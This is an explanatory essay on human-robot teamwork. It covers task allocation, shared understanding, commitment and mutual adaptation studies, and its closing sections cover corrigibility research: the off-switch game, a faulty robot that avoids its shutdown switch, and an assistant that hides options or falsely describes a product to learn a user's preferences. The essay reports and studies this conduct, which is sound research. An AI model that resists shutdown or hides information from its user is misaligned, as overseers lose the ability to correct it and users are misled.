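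Ana and a robot have two jobs to do, pans and plates. There are four possible allocations, including two in which they share a job, and each starts with a probability of 25 percent. Ana then steps towards the pans and the robot towards the plates. Each step is three times as likely if the worker has that job than if they have the other. "Ana pans, robot plates" therefore gets a weight of $3 \times 3 = 9$, the reverse gets 1, and the two shared-job allocations get 3 each. This raises the probability of the first allocation to 9/16, or 56 percent, and another pair of steps like these raises it to 81 percent.

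The robot includes its own movements in this calculation but ignores what it privately meant to do, so it reasons as a bystander would, from evidence that everyone can see. This helps to stop the regress in which each partner predicts the other's predictions, because both work from the same public history and tend to reach the same answer. They can still reach different answers, because each does its own approximate planning, with some randomness.

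The agent then acts on the most likely allocation. If its partner has a different sub-task, it predicts the partner's movements with a simple model and plans around them. If they share a sub-task, it works out the best joint plan as if a single planner controlled them both, then carries out its own part. Agents planning this way found that they could pass food across a counter that neither could cross.

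Wang and colleagues compared Bayesian Delegation with four simpler agents in nine combinations of kitchen and recipe. Each agent first worked with copies of itself, for at most 100 steps:

| Agent | Can share a sub-task | Learns from others' actions | Steps with two agents | Steps with three agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | Yes | Yes | 35.3 | 34.5 |
| Fixed beliefs | Yes | No | 37.6 | 41.3 |
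| Uniform starting beliefs | Yes | Yes | 50.4 | 56.8 |
| Divide and conquer | No | Yes | 71.6 | 67.2 |
| Greedy | No | No | 71.1 | 75.9 |

With two agents, learning from the partner's actions saved only about two steps on average. Being able to represent a sub-task as shared seems to have mattered far more, although in one kitchen a counter separated the agents, so an agent that couldn't share a sub-task was bound to fail there. Learning helped more with three agents, and with a salad that they could assemble in three orders. Agents that didn't learn often got stuck with one holding a plate and the other a lettuce, each waiting for the other to put something down. Bayesian Delegation resolved this by letting one agent yield.

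Bayesian Delegation's advantage was much smaller when agents worked with other types of agent. It averaged 48.3 steps, compared with 48.8 for the agent with uniform starting beliefs and 50.0 for the one with fixed beliefs. The difference between 48.3 and 48.8 is within the margin of error.

No person cooked with any of these agents, but Wang and colleagues showed 45 people six scenes of two agents working together. As each scene went on, the participants rated how likely it was that each agent was doing each sub-task. Bayesian Delegation's inferences matched the average ratings better than the other four models' did. This is evidence about how people interpret a team from the outside, and the method also makes its inferences from that position.

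So agents can divide a short task well by representing it as joint and predicting each other, without any commitment. But the test gave agents no reason to abandon a commitment, because none had anything better to do and the recipe never changed. The agents also couldn't detect when they had finished their part of a shared sub-task, so one that had passed the lettuce across for chopping didn't recognize that it was free to move on. Wang and colleagues expect that longer collaborations and larger groups will also need norms and conventions.

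### Keeping the understanding up to date

During a longer task, even knowledge of who is doing what goes out of date. This is the main theme of "Human-robot teams depend on alignment", a *Nature Electronics* article by Dana Kulić and colleagues. According to a summary by CSIRO (2026), the Australian research agency where Kulić is a science fellow, human and robot need a current understanding of each other's abilities and limits, the task and situation, and their roles and timing. Kulić and colleagues use "alignment" to mean shared understanding, not value alignment. *Alignment Under Pressure* (2025), on clinical teams, similarly defines team alignment as actively maintaining shared understanding.

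A robot's abilities can vary a great deal with the circumstances. Ana may have seen it stack dry mugs all week and not know that wet glasses slip from its gripper. The robot may not know that she is in a hurry tonight and would rather leave the pans. Without this knowledge, they would make a poor team even if each were good at their own work.

More communication doesn't always help. Kulić and colleagues argue that information has to reach the right teammate at the right time and in a useful form, without adding needless work. This fits the study of writing assistants in which people took longest with a model instructed to ask questions. A robot also can't easily tell when to speak. Zhao (2026) found in *Integrating Learning and Collaboration for Human-Robot Alignment* that a robot's uncertainty only partly matches people's judgments of when they need to step in. A robot that asked for help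 whenever it was unsure would sometimes interrupt Ana unnecessarily.

CSIRO also reports that researchers need better measures of alignment to find out when a mismatch matters and how much agreement a given task requires. Nikolaidis and Shah's measure compares the robot's policy with what the person writes down, so it describes only one moment and requires stopping to ask her. *Communication to Completion* (2025) proposes an "alignment factor" for teams of software agents that changes as the agents exchange messages. A higher factor makes the agents work more efficiently, but this appears to be a rule of the simulation. If so, we can't use it to learn how much shared understanding helps a real team. There is also no settled definition of alignment. In *A Taxonomy of Conceptual Alignment in Human-Robot Dialogue*, Zhang, Sun and Guo (2026) complain of competing interpretations of the word within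 dialogue research alone.

### Commitment or reliable behaviour

Ana and the robot may understand each other perfectly, and both know that the robot will abandon the plates whenever it finds something more useful to do. Ana would then have to work out what the robot might find more useful before she could plan her evening around the plates. If the robot keeps to what they agreed, she can plan without working this out.

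The case against building commitments into a robot is that circumstances can change after an agreement is made. If a glass rolls towards the edge of the table, a robot that keeps working on the pans is a worse partner than one that stops to catch the glass. Gilbert's and Bratman's accounts both allow for this. Gilbert says that a person may be justified, all things considered, in breaking a joint commitment, and in Bratman's account plans resist reconsideration only when there is no new information. A designer could require the robot to keep an agreed role unless the gain from switching is large, and to tell Ana when it switches. The right threshold would depend on the task, and none of the studies here measured one.

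People may expect more than reliable behaviour from some robots. In an experiment published in *Science Robotics* and reported in Srugim's *הבעות פנים ברובוטים*, 50 adults each spent about two and a half hours with one of two versions of a humanoid robot. A hidden operator ran both versions from a fixed script. One made eye contact, nodded, gestured and said things like "uh-huh". The other spoke the same words but hardly moved. Both behaved faultlessly for two sessions, then in the third began to interrupt, give irrelevant answers and ask people to repeat themselves.

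The expressive robot's mistakes produced more activity in brain areas associated with judging other people's intentions, while the same mistakes by the still robot did not. The expressive robot's influence on people's decisions also fell by more than half. The researchers conclude that people took its errors as a breach between persons rather than a technical fault. Brain activity is only indirect evidence for this, and the participants were having a conversation rather than sharing a task. But if the conclusion is right, a robot that nods along while Ana explains who does the pans may lead her to expect a commitment that its program doesn't contain.

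To do the work, a robot probably only needs to behave as a committed partner would. It should keep doing its agreed part even when switching would bring a small advantage, report when that part is done or has become impossible, and ask before it leaves. Bratman's account is easier to build from than Gilbert's because it describes what intentions do in planning. Gilbert's joint commitment also requires the robot to owe Ana something, and better engineering may not settle whether it would.

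Designers also have a practical reason not to copy Gilbert's version exactly. A joint commitment binds both sides, so the robot would have the standing to rebuke Ana for going to bed before the pans were done. Most people would presumably want a robot that keeps its side of the agreement but lets them withdraw.

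## When human and robot adapt to each other

An agreement about the pans may cover only one evening, but habits soon form around it. If the robot always soaks the pans, Ana may stop scraping them. The robot learns from what she does, so it then learns that she leaves pans dirty. Each is now learning from behaviour that the other has changed.

### Two learners and a poor habit

A best response is only useful if the other player's policy stays the same for a while. If Ana learns too, what she does on evening $t+1$ depends on what the robot did on evening $t$, and vice versa. In the simplest case, each plays the best response (BR) to the other's last policy:

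$$\pi_R^{t+1} = \text{BR}(\pi_H^{t}), \qquad \pi_H^{t+1} = \text{BR}(\pi_R^{t})$$

The robot's information about her is then always one evening out of date. Suppose Ana can hand plates over or stack them in the sink, and the robot can wait by the dishwasher or come back later to load. The pair's score is:

| | Robot waits | Robot loads later |
|---|---|---|
| Ana hands plates over | 10 | 0 |
| Ana stacks plates | 0 | 6 |

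On Monday the person stacks the plates while the robot waits, and they score nothing. On Tuesday each adjusts to what the other did on Monday, so the person tries to hand plates to the robot, but it has gone away until later. They could keep failing to coordinate in this way all week.

Ana and the robot could also settle on the worse arrangement. If she stacks and the robot loads later, neither can improve the score by changing alone, although the other arrangement would earn 10 points. If Ana hands plates over with probability $p$, waiting is better for the robot only when $10p > 6(1-p)$, or $p$ is above 37.5 percent. The robot will see little evidence that $p$ is that high, because Ana has no reason to hand plates to a robot that isn't there.

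The algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid the first problem by having the human change her policy only rarely. Real people may change their behavior more often, so designers have tried training both partners together or giving the robot a model of how people change.

### Swapping jobs

Human teams sometimes train by rotating positions, so that each member learns what the others' jobs involve. Nikolaidis and Shah turned this practice into an algorithm. Their robot stores two things. The table $T(s, a, s')$ gives the probability that, if the robot takes action $a$ in situation $s$, the human's next move will lead to situation $s'$. It therefore describes what the robot expects from her. The reward $R(s, a)$ describes what the robot thinks she wants from it. Training repeats three steps:

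1. In the forward phase, both do their usual jobs. The robot follows its current policy, counts what the human does and updates $T$.
2. In the rotation phase, they swap. The human does the robot's job, and each action $a$ she takes in situation $s$ raises $R(s, a)$ by a fixed amount. The robot does her job by choosing actions at random according to $T$.
3. The robot computes a new best policy from the updated $T$ and $R$.

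The designer gives the robot a starting guess about the human and decides how many real observations that guess counts as. Say it counts as ten, five of Ana handing plates over and five of her stacking them. If she then hands plates over the next five times, the robot's estimate rises from 50 percent to $(5+5)/15$, or 67 percent.

The human also learns from rotation. When the robot plays her part, she sees what it expects her to do, and when she does its job, she finds out what it needs from her.

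Nikolaidis and Shah tested this with 36 people recruited from MIT. Each person placed screws in three positions, and an industrial robot drilled them. Some people liked to place all the screws first, while others wanted each one drilled as soon as it was placed. The researchers asked each person which they preferred, then deliberately started the robot with a different policy. People trained with a virtual robot, then did the task with the real one. One group cross-trained, while the other always placed the screws and trained the robot by rating its actions.

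| Measure | Cross-training | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's actions that matched what the person wanted | 96% | 75% |
| "Performed her role exactly according to my preference" (out of 5) | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| Trusted the robot to do the right thing at the right time (out of 5) | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Time with both in motion | 5.4 s | 3.2 s |
| Time the person spent waiting | 7.2 s | 10.2 s |
| Time the robot spent waiting | 4.6 s | 9.2 s |

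The first row measures shared understanding and the last three measure fluency. The fluency figures cover only the 20 people who wanted to place the next screw while the robot drilled the previous one, because other preferences involve more waiting by design. Nikolaidis and Shah report that cross-training reduced people's waiting by 41 percent, but their averages give a reduction of 29 percent. The 41 percent is how much longer the other group waited than the cross-trained group.

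Some people in the ratings group waited because they weren't sure what the robot would do next. Some also stood further away while it moved. After training, the robot was less uncertain about what cross-trained people would do next, although this comparison leaves out the eight participants who changed their preference along the way.

The experiment doesn't show that swapping jobs caused these gains. The cross-training group also demonstrated the robot's job, while the other group only rated the robot's actions. A demonstration gives the robot more information than a bad rating, which rules out one action without showing the right one. A third group that demonstrated the drilling but never saw the robot do their own job would help separate the two explanations.

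### When to insist and when to give way

Cross-training moves the robot towards what the person already prefers, so it can't help the person change a poor habit. Nikolaidis (2017), in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, lets the robot influence the person as well. In his main example, a person and a mobile robot carry a table out of a room. They have to turn it first, and the table only moves if both turn it the same way. The better direction has the robot facing the door, because its sensors point forward, but a person who doesn't know this may prefer the other direction.

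His bounded-memory model assumes that people decide what to do from the last few steps of the interaction and ignore anything earlier. A person who has been working one way and sees the robot working another switches to the robot's way with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise carries on as before. Nikolaidis calls $\alpha$ her adaptability. The probability that she still hasn't switched after $n$ attempts is

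$$P(\text{not switched}) = (1-\alpha)^n$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, about 34 percent of people will still be doing it their own way after three attempts, since $0.7^3 = 0.343$.

The robot doesn't know $\alpha$ for a new partner, so it keeps a belief over five values: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Each time she keeps to her own way, it multiplies its belief in each value by $1-\alpha$ and rescales. If the five values start out equally likely, the estimate falls quickly:

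| Times she has kept to her own way | Estimated chance that she switches next time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 3 | 12% |

Whether the robot should try again depends on what it could gain. Suppose the better way is worth 10 points, her way is worth 6, and each failed attempt loses 1 point through delay. If the robot insists once more and then gives way, its expected score is $10\alpha + (6-1)(1-\alpha)$, using its current estimate for $\alpha$. Giving way now earns 6. Insisting is better when the estimate is above 20 percent, so the robot tries again after the first refusal and gives way after the second. If the better way were worth 20 points, the threshold would be about 7 percent and the robot would insist for longer.

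Nikolaidis's robot makes this trade-off by planning over the whole task. He models the task as a POMDP in which the robot observes the table's position and recent moves, and only $\alpha$ is hidden. Under the resulting policy, the robot insists with people who seem adaptable and gives way to those who don't, without needing a separate rule for each type of person.

### Carrying a table online

Nikolaidis tested the policy online with 69 people, who chose turns by clicking buttons and watched video clips of the result. The table started slightly rotated towards the worse position to encourage people to prefer it, and he excluded anyone who chose the robot's way at the start. One group worked with the adaptive robot. A second group worked with a robot that always insisted on its way, so they had to adapt to finish. A third group cross-trained.

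With the adaptive robot, 57 percent of people ended up doing the task the better way, compared with 26 percent after cross-training. People with the adaptive robot also trusted it more than others trusted a robot that always insisted, although the difference was only just significant (p = 0.048). Satisfaction didn't differ between these two groups, perhaps because people had only clicked through a short task. About a fifth of the people whose robot always insisted made negative comments about it, and one called it "poorly designed".

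The comparison with cross-training is less informative than the two percentages suggest, because cross-training is meant to teach the robot the person's way. The comparison does show that a robot can often change people's minds without losing their trust, at least when they are clicking buttons. Nikolaidis points out that cross-training had improved fluency with a real robot, which this study couldn't measure. Participants also never had to get a real table through a door, so their trust didn't depend on whether the robot's way was better.

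In a pilot with 30 people, the model assumed that people considered only the previous step. In 23 percent of cases, the human and robot switched at the same time and then switched back. When a person went back to her original way, her choice matched what the robot had done a step earlier, so the robot mistook her for an adaptable partner and insisted on its own way. Extending the model's memory to three steps fixed this, because the robot could then see that she had gone back to her own preference.

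### Trust without a change of habit

If the robot gives way, people might trust it more and be more willing to follow it later. Nikolaidis tested this with 43 people who carried the table four times. After the second trial, the robot reset its belief about $\alpha$ and tried again to persuade them.

People who trusted the robot more beforehand and had less confidence in themselves were more likely to adapt in the first two trials. Those who didn't adapt trusted the robot more after it gave way, but only 13 percent of them switched in the second half. Their confidence in themselves had also risen. Nikolaidis's explanation is that they had completed the task their own way and expected to be able to do so again. By giving way, the robot had helped to reinforce the habit it was meant to change. Overall, the share of people who followed the robot's way rose from 47 to 53 percent, which isn't a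 significant difference.

A person's adaptability in one task also only roughly predicted their adaptability in the next. In a follow-up study, 58 people also had to get past the robot in a hallway. Of those who had insisted on their own way with the table, 21 percent adapted to the robot in the hallway, compared with 50 percent of those who had adapted with the table. A robot that has learned that Ana won't change how she stacks plates should therefore lower its estimate of the chance that she will change how she stores pans, but it shouldn't assume she will refuse.

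### Giving up points now for better habits later

In the bounded-memory model, a person adapts by copying the robot's way of doing the task. But the best response is often to do something different from the robot, and people can find that response only if they know what the robot can do. Nikolaidis therefore built a second model, in which a person picks the best response based on a possibly mistaken idea of the robot's abilities. Each time the robot tries an action, the person learns its true consequences with some probability.

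In his test, a person and a robot cleared bottles from a table over three rounds. The robot couldn't lift the further bottle unless the person emptied it first, and people didn't know this. Picking up only the closest bottle was worth 1 point. Trying to pick up both was worth 0 if the robot failed and 4 if the person had emptied the second one. If people learn from a failure with probability 0.9, a robot that tries for both bottles every time can expect

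$$0 + 0.9 \times 4 + 0.99 \times 4 = 7.56 \text{ points.}$$

The 0.99 is the chance that she has learned from at least one of two failures. A robot that takes the safe point first and then tries for both can expect only $1 + 0 + 3.6 = 4.6$, because she learns nothing about the second bottle from its first action. The robot should therefore start with the attempt that will fail.

The experiment compared the robot that failed first with one that wrongly assumed people would learn everything about its abilities from any one action. The second robot began by picking up the closest bottle, and in one version of the test, six of its ten partners still didn't know in the second round that they had to empty the other bottle. The robot that failed first scored significantly higher. People learned somewhat less reliably than the model assumed. In the second round, 73 percent emptied the right bottle,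 and by the third everyone did.

Nikolaidis also proves that if a lesson that sets back the task is worth giving at all, the robot should give it early, because that leaves more rounds in which to benefit. The proof covers a version of the model in which the robot can see whether its partner has learned. His simulations suggest that the advantage shrinks over very long interactions, since people eventually learn the robot's limits anyway. In a home, the robot should show Ana in the first week that wet glasses slip from its gripper, preferably using a plastic glass. Here the robot changes her behaviour by correcting a false belief, which isn't true of every kind of influence.

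### Habits change in jumps

These models specify in advance how a person adapts. *Becoming Team Members* (van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx, 2021) instead observed how 24 people adapted while working with a learning robot in a computer simulation. Each pair had to free an earthquake victim from a pile of rocks. The robot could lift and break large rocks, which the human couldn't, but it didn't predict which rocks would fall on the victim. Each person played one level five times and a harder one three times.

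The robot chose among three ready-made strategies: picking up all kinds of rocks, mostly leaving the small ones to the human, or breaking large ones. For each phase of the rescue, it stored an estimate of how well each strategy worked, starting at zero. Every outcome received a negative score based on the time taken and any harm to the victim, so untried strategies always had higher estimates than tried ones. The robot therefore tried all three in its first three runs.

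People rated the collaboration as less fluent in the second and third runs, when the robot was exploring strategies that were harder to follow. Their ratings recovered in the fourth run, then fell again when the harder level began.

Van Zoelen and colleagues identified 23 interaction patterns from recordings and interviews. Five were stable ways of working, such as alternating between acting and waiting for the robot, or mainly keeping it from causing damage. The other 18 were sudden adaptations, which often followed a surprise or a discovery about the partner. For example, some people tried to communicate by moving close to the robot, and others started work as soon as it did.

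Eight people never really adapted to the robot, six learned to balance acting and waiting, and seven learned to direct it by standing on the rocks they wanted it to lift or break. With this last group, the robot began to favour the two strategies they were using before the harder level required them. Van Zoelen and colleagues take this as a sign that the team as a whole was learning. They didn't test the difference statistically, though, and people could instead have learned to direct the robot because it happened to respond well in their games.

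Most pairs didn't clearly settle on one way of working within eight runs. Van Zoelen and colleagues argue that settling is a poor measure of success in a task that keeps changing, and that a robot should store patterns that have worked and reuse them. This seems right for a rescue team, but Ana would probably want the robot in her kitchen to settle, because the dishes are much the same every evening.

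In the November 2025 thesis *Human-Machine Co-Learning*, Van Zoelen found the same mixture of stable patterns and sudden shifts with two physical robots, one controlled by a hidden person and one that learned by itself. This is closer to Nikolaidis's picture of a person who switches from one way of working to another than to a gradual drift, but events in the task, as well as the robot's behaviour, could trigger a switch.

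The thesis argues, contrary to Nikolaidis, that a robot can adapt properly to a person without a formal model of that person, since the learning robots did so from rewards alone. But their teams couldn't always sustain a good pattern, and some never performed well. Van Zoelen suspects this was partly because the partners had no way to talk about the patterns they had found.

The next study therefore gave people an interface for describing a pattern that had worked, so the machine could reuse it when it applied. Teams with the interface improved more over time than teams without it, although not in more complex situations. People also rated the collaboration much more highly when they had the interface. But they used it to tell the machine what to do, and the mutual adaptation seen in the other teams broke down. If Ana writes the agreement and the robot carries it out, the arrangement may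 suit her very well, but the robot has no way to suggest swapping jobs to get the pans done faster.

### A robot that teaches by helping less

Sometimes the goal is for the person to become more skilled. If Ana wants to learn to fillet a fish, a robot that takes the knife whenever she hesitates will produce good fillets, but she won't learn to cut them well herself. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, with people learning to race drones in a simulator.

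Their coach shares the controls. It mixes the learner's command $a^L$ with the command of an expert program, $a^*$:

$$a = \lambda\, a^* + (1-\lambda)\, a^L$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.25 and the learner steers 10 degrees where the expert would steer 30, the drone steers 15. The coach sets $\lambda$ from moment to moment and separately for each control, so it might hold the drone's height steady while leaving the steering to the learner.

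In an assistance game, both players want the task to go well now, so the robot would keep $\lambda$ high with a beginner. Wang and colleagues instead give the coach a reward of its own, the score the learner could expect if the coach stopped helping at that moment:

$$r^C(s_t, \theta_t) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r^{\text{task}}(s_{t+k}, a^L_{t+k}) \;\Big|\; \text{no help from now on}\Big]$$

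In this formula $\theta_t$ is the learner's current skill, between 0 and 1. The coach can't see it, so has to estimate it from how the learner flies.

This reward takes a lot of computation because it depends on laps that the learner never flies. The coach is therefore trained with simulated learners whose skill level it has access to, and at each step it receives a reward of $\theta_t - \theta_{t-1}$, the increase in the learner's skill. Wang and colleagues prove that if more skill means better solo flying, a coach that is always at least as likely as another to improve the learner's skill will do at least as well on the original reward.

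The simulated learners have a chance of improving after each success or failure, in a model that Wang and colleagues compare to Nikolaidis's. Beginners gain most from success, while skilled learners gain more from mistakes than beginners do. A coach trained with them therefore has a reason to help beginners succeed and to let better pilots crash. This strategy is partly built into the simulation, so only a test with real learners can show whether it is good teaching.

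In a study with 33 people, learners' lap times fell by an average of 27.9 percent after 40 minutes of training with a new coaching method, compared with 11.3 and 6.2 percent with two existing methods. At those averages, a pilot who started at 30 seconds a lap would reach about 21.6 seconds with the new method, and 26.6 or 28.1 with the others. The study tested only one skill in a simulator, where crashes do no damage, and the training was too short to show how long the improvement lasts.

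Wang and colleagues say that coaching is a non-cooperative game because the learner will happily accept help that makes her faster now. But that depends on what she wants. If Ana asked for lessons, she presumably wants to be able to fillet a fish alone, and she and the robot could share a reward that includes this skill. Their goals do conflict on an evening when she only wants dinner and the robot still withholds help to teach her.

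### Minutes of evidence about years of use

Researchers don't yet agree on what to call this mutual adaptation. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024) reviewed about 80 papers published before January 2024 and found "co-adaptation", "co-learning", "mutual adaptation", "mutual learning" and "co-evolution" in use, sometimes interchangeably. A few papers used such terms even when only the machine adapted.

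Van Zoelen and colleagues propose distinguishing three of the terms partly by how long each process takes. Co-adaptation takes seconds to hours and may not last. Co-learning takes hours to weeks, has improvement as an explicit goal, and produces behaviour that persists. Co-evolution takes weeks to years. They acknowledge that, by this standard, their own rescue study was about co-adaptation.

The methods also vary. Kumar and colleagues found that papers often reported "accuracy" without making clear whether they meant the algorithm's or the team's, and that some based it on people's impressions of the interaction. Nearly a third of the papers had no participants. The studies with participants often had small samples, and most were done in laboratories. The review's totals vary between 77 and 82 papers, so its percentages are approximate.

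The studies described here were also short. Depending on the study, people cross-trained for three rounds, carried the table two or four times, cleared bottles for three rounds, ran eight rescues or practised flying for 40 minutes. Kumar and colleagues call for research over longer periods. They cite a month-long study of families learning with a social robot at home, but such work is rare.

A short study can make people seem less adaptable than they are. Suppose Ana has an adaptability of 0.05 per evening. In an experiment with four trials, she would have an 81 percent chance of never switching, and the researchers would probably record her as someone who doesn't adapt. If a robot at home insisted every evening for three months, the same formula gives a 99 percent chance that she would switch. None of these experiments ran long enough to show whether a person's adaptability stays constant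 over three months, or whether she would get tired of the robot first.

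## Correction, influence and oversight inside a team

A robot that sticks to its own way of working for three months should still stop when Ana tells it to. If it maximises a reward, it may have a reason not to, because it usually gets no more reward once it is off. But if it is unsure what Ana wants, her telling it to stop is also evidence that its plan was bad.

### Why an unsure robot waits

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to let it go ahead or switch it off. Both players receive $U$, the value of the action to the human, if the robot acts, and 0 if it is off. The human knows $U$, while the robot has only a belief about it.

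Suppose the robot finds an unlabelled tub in the fridge and plans to throw it out. Doing so gains 10 points if Ana wants the tub gone and loses 10 if she is saving it. The robot estimates a 60 percent chance that she wants it gone, so acting at once is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$ points on average. If the robot waits for Ana's decision and she always judges correctly, she lets it throw the tub out only when she wants it gone, so waiting is worth $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$ points on average.

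Now let her make the wrong decision with probability $e$. She then allows a good action with probability $1-e$ and a bad one with probability $e$, so waiting is worth

$$0.6\,(1-e) \times 10 \;-\; 0.4\,e \times 10 \;=\; 6 - 10e$$

This is more than 2 as long as $e$ is below 0.4, which is also the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. The two numbers match because, when a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, a robot that leans towards acting should wait whenever Ana is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 95 percent sure about the tub should still wait for someone who errs 2 percent of the time, but not for someone who errs 10 percent.

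Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result for a human who judges perfectly. Let $\pi_H(U)$ be the probability that she lets the robot go ahead. The robot's incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_H(U)\, U\big] - \max\big\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\big\}$$

which is $6 - 2 = 4$ in the example. With a perfect judge, $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way. The proof relies on her choice depending on $U$. A power cut also switches the robot off, but it says nothing about the tub, so the robot gains nothing by leaving itself open to one. A robot that is certain of $U$ has nothing to learn from Ana either. If she might make a mistake, it does better to bypass her.

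People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The paper models this with the same kind of noisy-choice model that robots use to interpret demonstrations. If $\beta$ is 0.1, Ana would misjudge an action worth plus or minus 10 points about 27 percent of the time, and one worth plus or minus 30 about 5 percent of the time. Even so, a robot shouldn't give everyone an off switch. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, shouldn't offer her one.

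A very unsure robot can't tell which actions are worth proposing, so a designer can't make a robot safe through uncertainty alone. In simulations, robots created the most value when their uncertainty matched the evidence they had. Extra uncertainty gave them a stronger incentive to wait but reduced the value they created, and reduced it more when they had more actions to choose from.

The game also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about $U$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, gather information and then decide for itself. A robot that works beside Ana has such a source every evening. After six months it may be 97 percent sure about tubs, and it should then wait for her decision only if she errs less than 3 percent of the time. Learning her preferences through their work together therefore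 weakens the robot's reason to accept correction, which is a problem when its confidence isn't justified.

### When the robot's uncertainty leaves out the mistake

Suppose the robot is spraying bleach on a wooden worktop and Ana shouts "stop". The robot is unsure whether she likes surfaces clean or very clean, but bleach is a good idea in both cases, so it can only interpret her "stop" as a mistake.

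Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, makes this objection with a small game. A hidden number $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth $2 - 52\theta$, so either 2 or −50, and a safe action is worth 1. In one case out of ten, a programmer has got a sign wrong and the robot computes $2 + 52\theta$ instead. The faulty robot calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, so it prefers that action whatever the human recommends. The robot is faulty and $\theta = 1$ in 5 percent of games, and these games subtract 2.5 points from the average score, more than all the other games can add to it.

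An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because being off is worth 0 and the faulty robot expects at least 2. It does help if the designer hard-codes obedience. The human can then recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot starts the risky one, which earns 0.9 points on average. But a faulty robot that can get what it wants without going near the switch will do so. Carey tries two ways of adjusting the reward to prevent this:

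- If shutting down earns a large reward, the robot shuts down even when it works properly.
- If shutting down earns exactly what the robot would have got by continuing, it no longer minds the switch. But then a trivial gain, such as reusing the switch's parts, is enough to make it avoid the switch.

A wrong model of the human can do similar damage. If Ana errs 5 percent of the time but the robot thinks she errs 45 percent of the time, it throws out the tub and earns an average of 2 points, when waiting would have earned 5.5. Trusting her too much loses less in this example. If the robot thinks she never errs but she is guessing, it waits and earns an average of 1 point, when throwing out the tub would have earned 2.

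One reply is to work out when the original result still holds. *Human Control* (2023), which Carey wrote with Tom Everitt, proves that a robot in an assistance game accepts shutdown under certain conditions, including that it knows what the human has observed and that she never requests an unnecessary shutdown. Ana will sometimes break the second condition, for example by stopping the robot because the phone rang.

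Other replies don't rely on the robot's uncertainty. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) ranks the robot's values so that no gain on a lower one can outweigh a loss on a higher one, and puts accepting correction near the top. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes an agent with incomplete preferences. The agent has no preference between a shorter and a longer run, so it has no reason to give anything up for a longer one.

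Neither reply makes the robot good at its job. Nayebi shows that accepting correction and doing more good than harm are logically independent, so a robot that always stops when told may already have ruined the worktop. Ana also wouldn't always want the robot to shut down immediately. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the right shutdown behaviour depends on the circumstances. A robot carrying hot oil should presumably put the pan down before shutting down.

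Carey recommends a small shutdown module that is simple enough for engineers to verify and works even when the rest of the program is wrong. This seems right for a household robot, with the module there for mistakes its designers didn't foresee. Uncertainty about the goal is still useful for mistakes they could foresee, such as the one with the tub, because it gives the robot a reason to ask.

### When a helpful assistant hides things

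Ana can only correct what she can see, and a robot that works with her affects what she sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) proves that even a robot that shares her goals should sometimes hide things from her. The paper calls this interference, which means taking an action that gives the human less information than another action with the same effect on the world.

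In the first example, a person wants to install one of ten versions of a program. She sees which versions are available, but only the assistant knows which will work with her other software. It can't send her a message, but it can remove versions from the list. The best it can do is hide those that won't work, so she can pick any version she sees.

Whether this counts as hiding information depends on what she knows about the assistant. She learns less from a shorter list than from the full one if she has no idea how the assistant chooses, but more if she knows that it removes only incompatible versions. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant doesn't interfere, meaning that it doesn't hide information from a human who knows its whole policy. If the assistant can also send messages freely, it never has to remove anything. But they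 expect interference to matter in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

The second, more troubling reason for an assistant to interfere is to learn what a person prefers. For example, a person is choosing between two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics processors, and only a little about which company made its main processor. The two available computers don't differ in whether they are built for graphics processors, so her choice would reveal only the weak preference. The assistant therefore describes one of them falsely so that they seem to differ in this way, and uses her choice when it later picks a computer for her. She loses little today and gets a better computer later, but she has made a decision based on a false description.

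The assistant wouldn't need this trick if the user could tell it her preference, or if she used her choice as a code. Emmons and colleagues consider the code implausible and note that asking before every decision would be annoying. They don't call the trick "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. Ana won't know her robot's policy that well, so the distinction may matter little to her.

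The third reason is that people choose imperfectly. Suppose a command has two settings. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better. The person chooses noisily, as before, with $\beta = 1$:

| What she reads | Chance that she picks the better setting | Average value |
|---|---|---|
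| Manual | 73% if it is worth 1, 99.9% if it is worth 7 | 3.86 |
| Summary | 98%, since she expects it to be worth 4 | 3.93 |

The summary does slightly better. Emmons and colleagues explain that a long manual is easier to misread, but the calculation doesn't include its length. The result depends on the assumption that people choose worse when the options are close in value. If Ana chose carelessly for some other reason, the summary might not help.

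They also ran a simulation in which a person picks one of five products. Each product has two qualities that add up to its value. The person sees one, and the assistant sees the other for some of the products. When she chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which amounts to choosing for her. As she became more reliable, hiding products lost more of the information that only she had. When the assistant knew nothing that she didn't, every hidden product lowered the score.

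All of these results assume that the assistant has the right goal. If it has the wrong one, it may hide the information Ana would need to notice the mistake. Filtering can also weaken the robot's reason to listen to her. If she can't see into the tub, her error rate may rise from 5 to 45 percent. Waiting for her is then worth 1.5 points, less than acting without her. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could show when they are interfering and let users override the interference. A kitchen robot, for example, could add a line under its dinner suggestions saying how many it left out and why.

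### Which Ana counts

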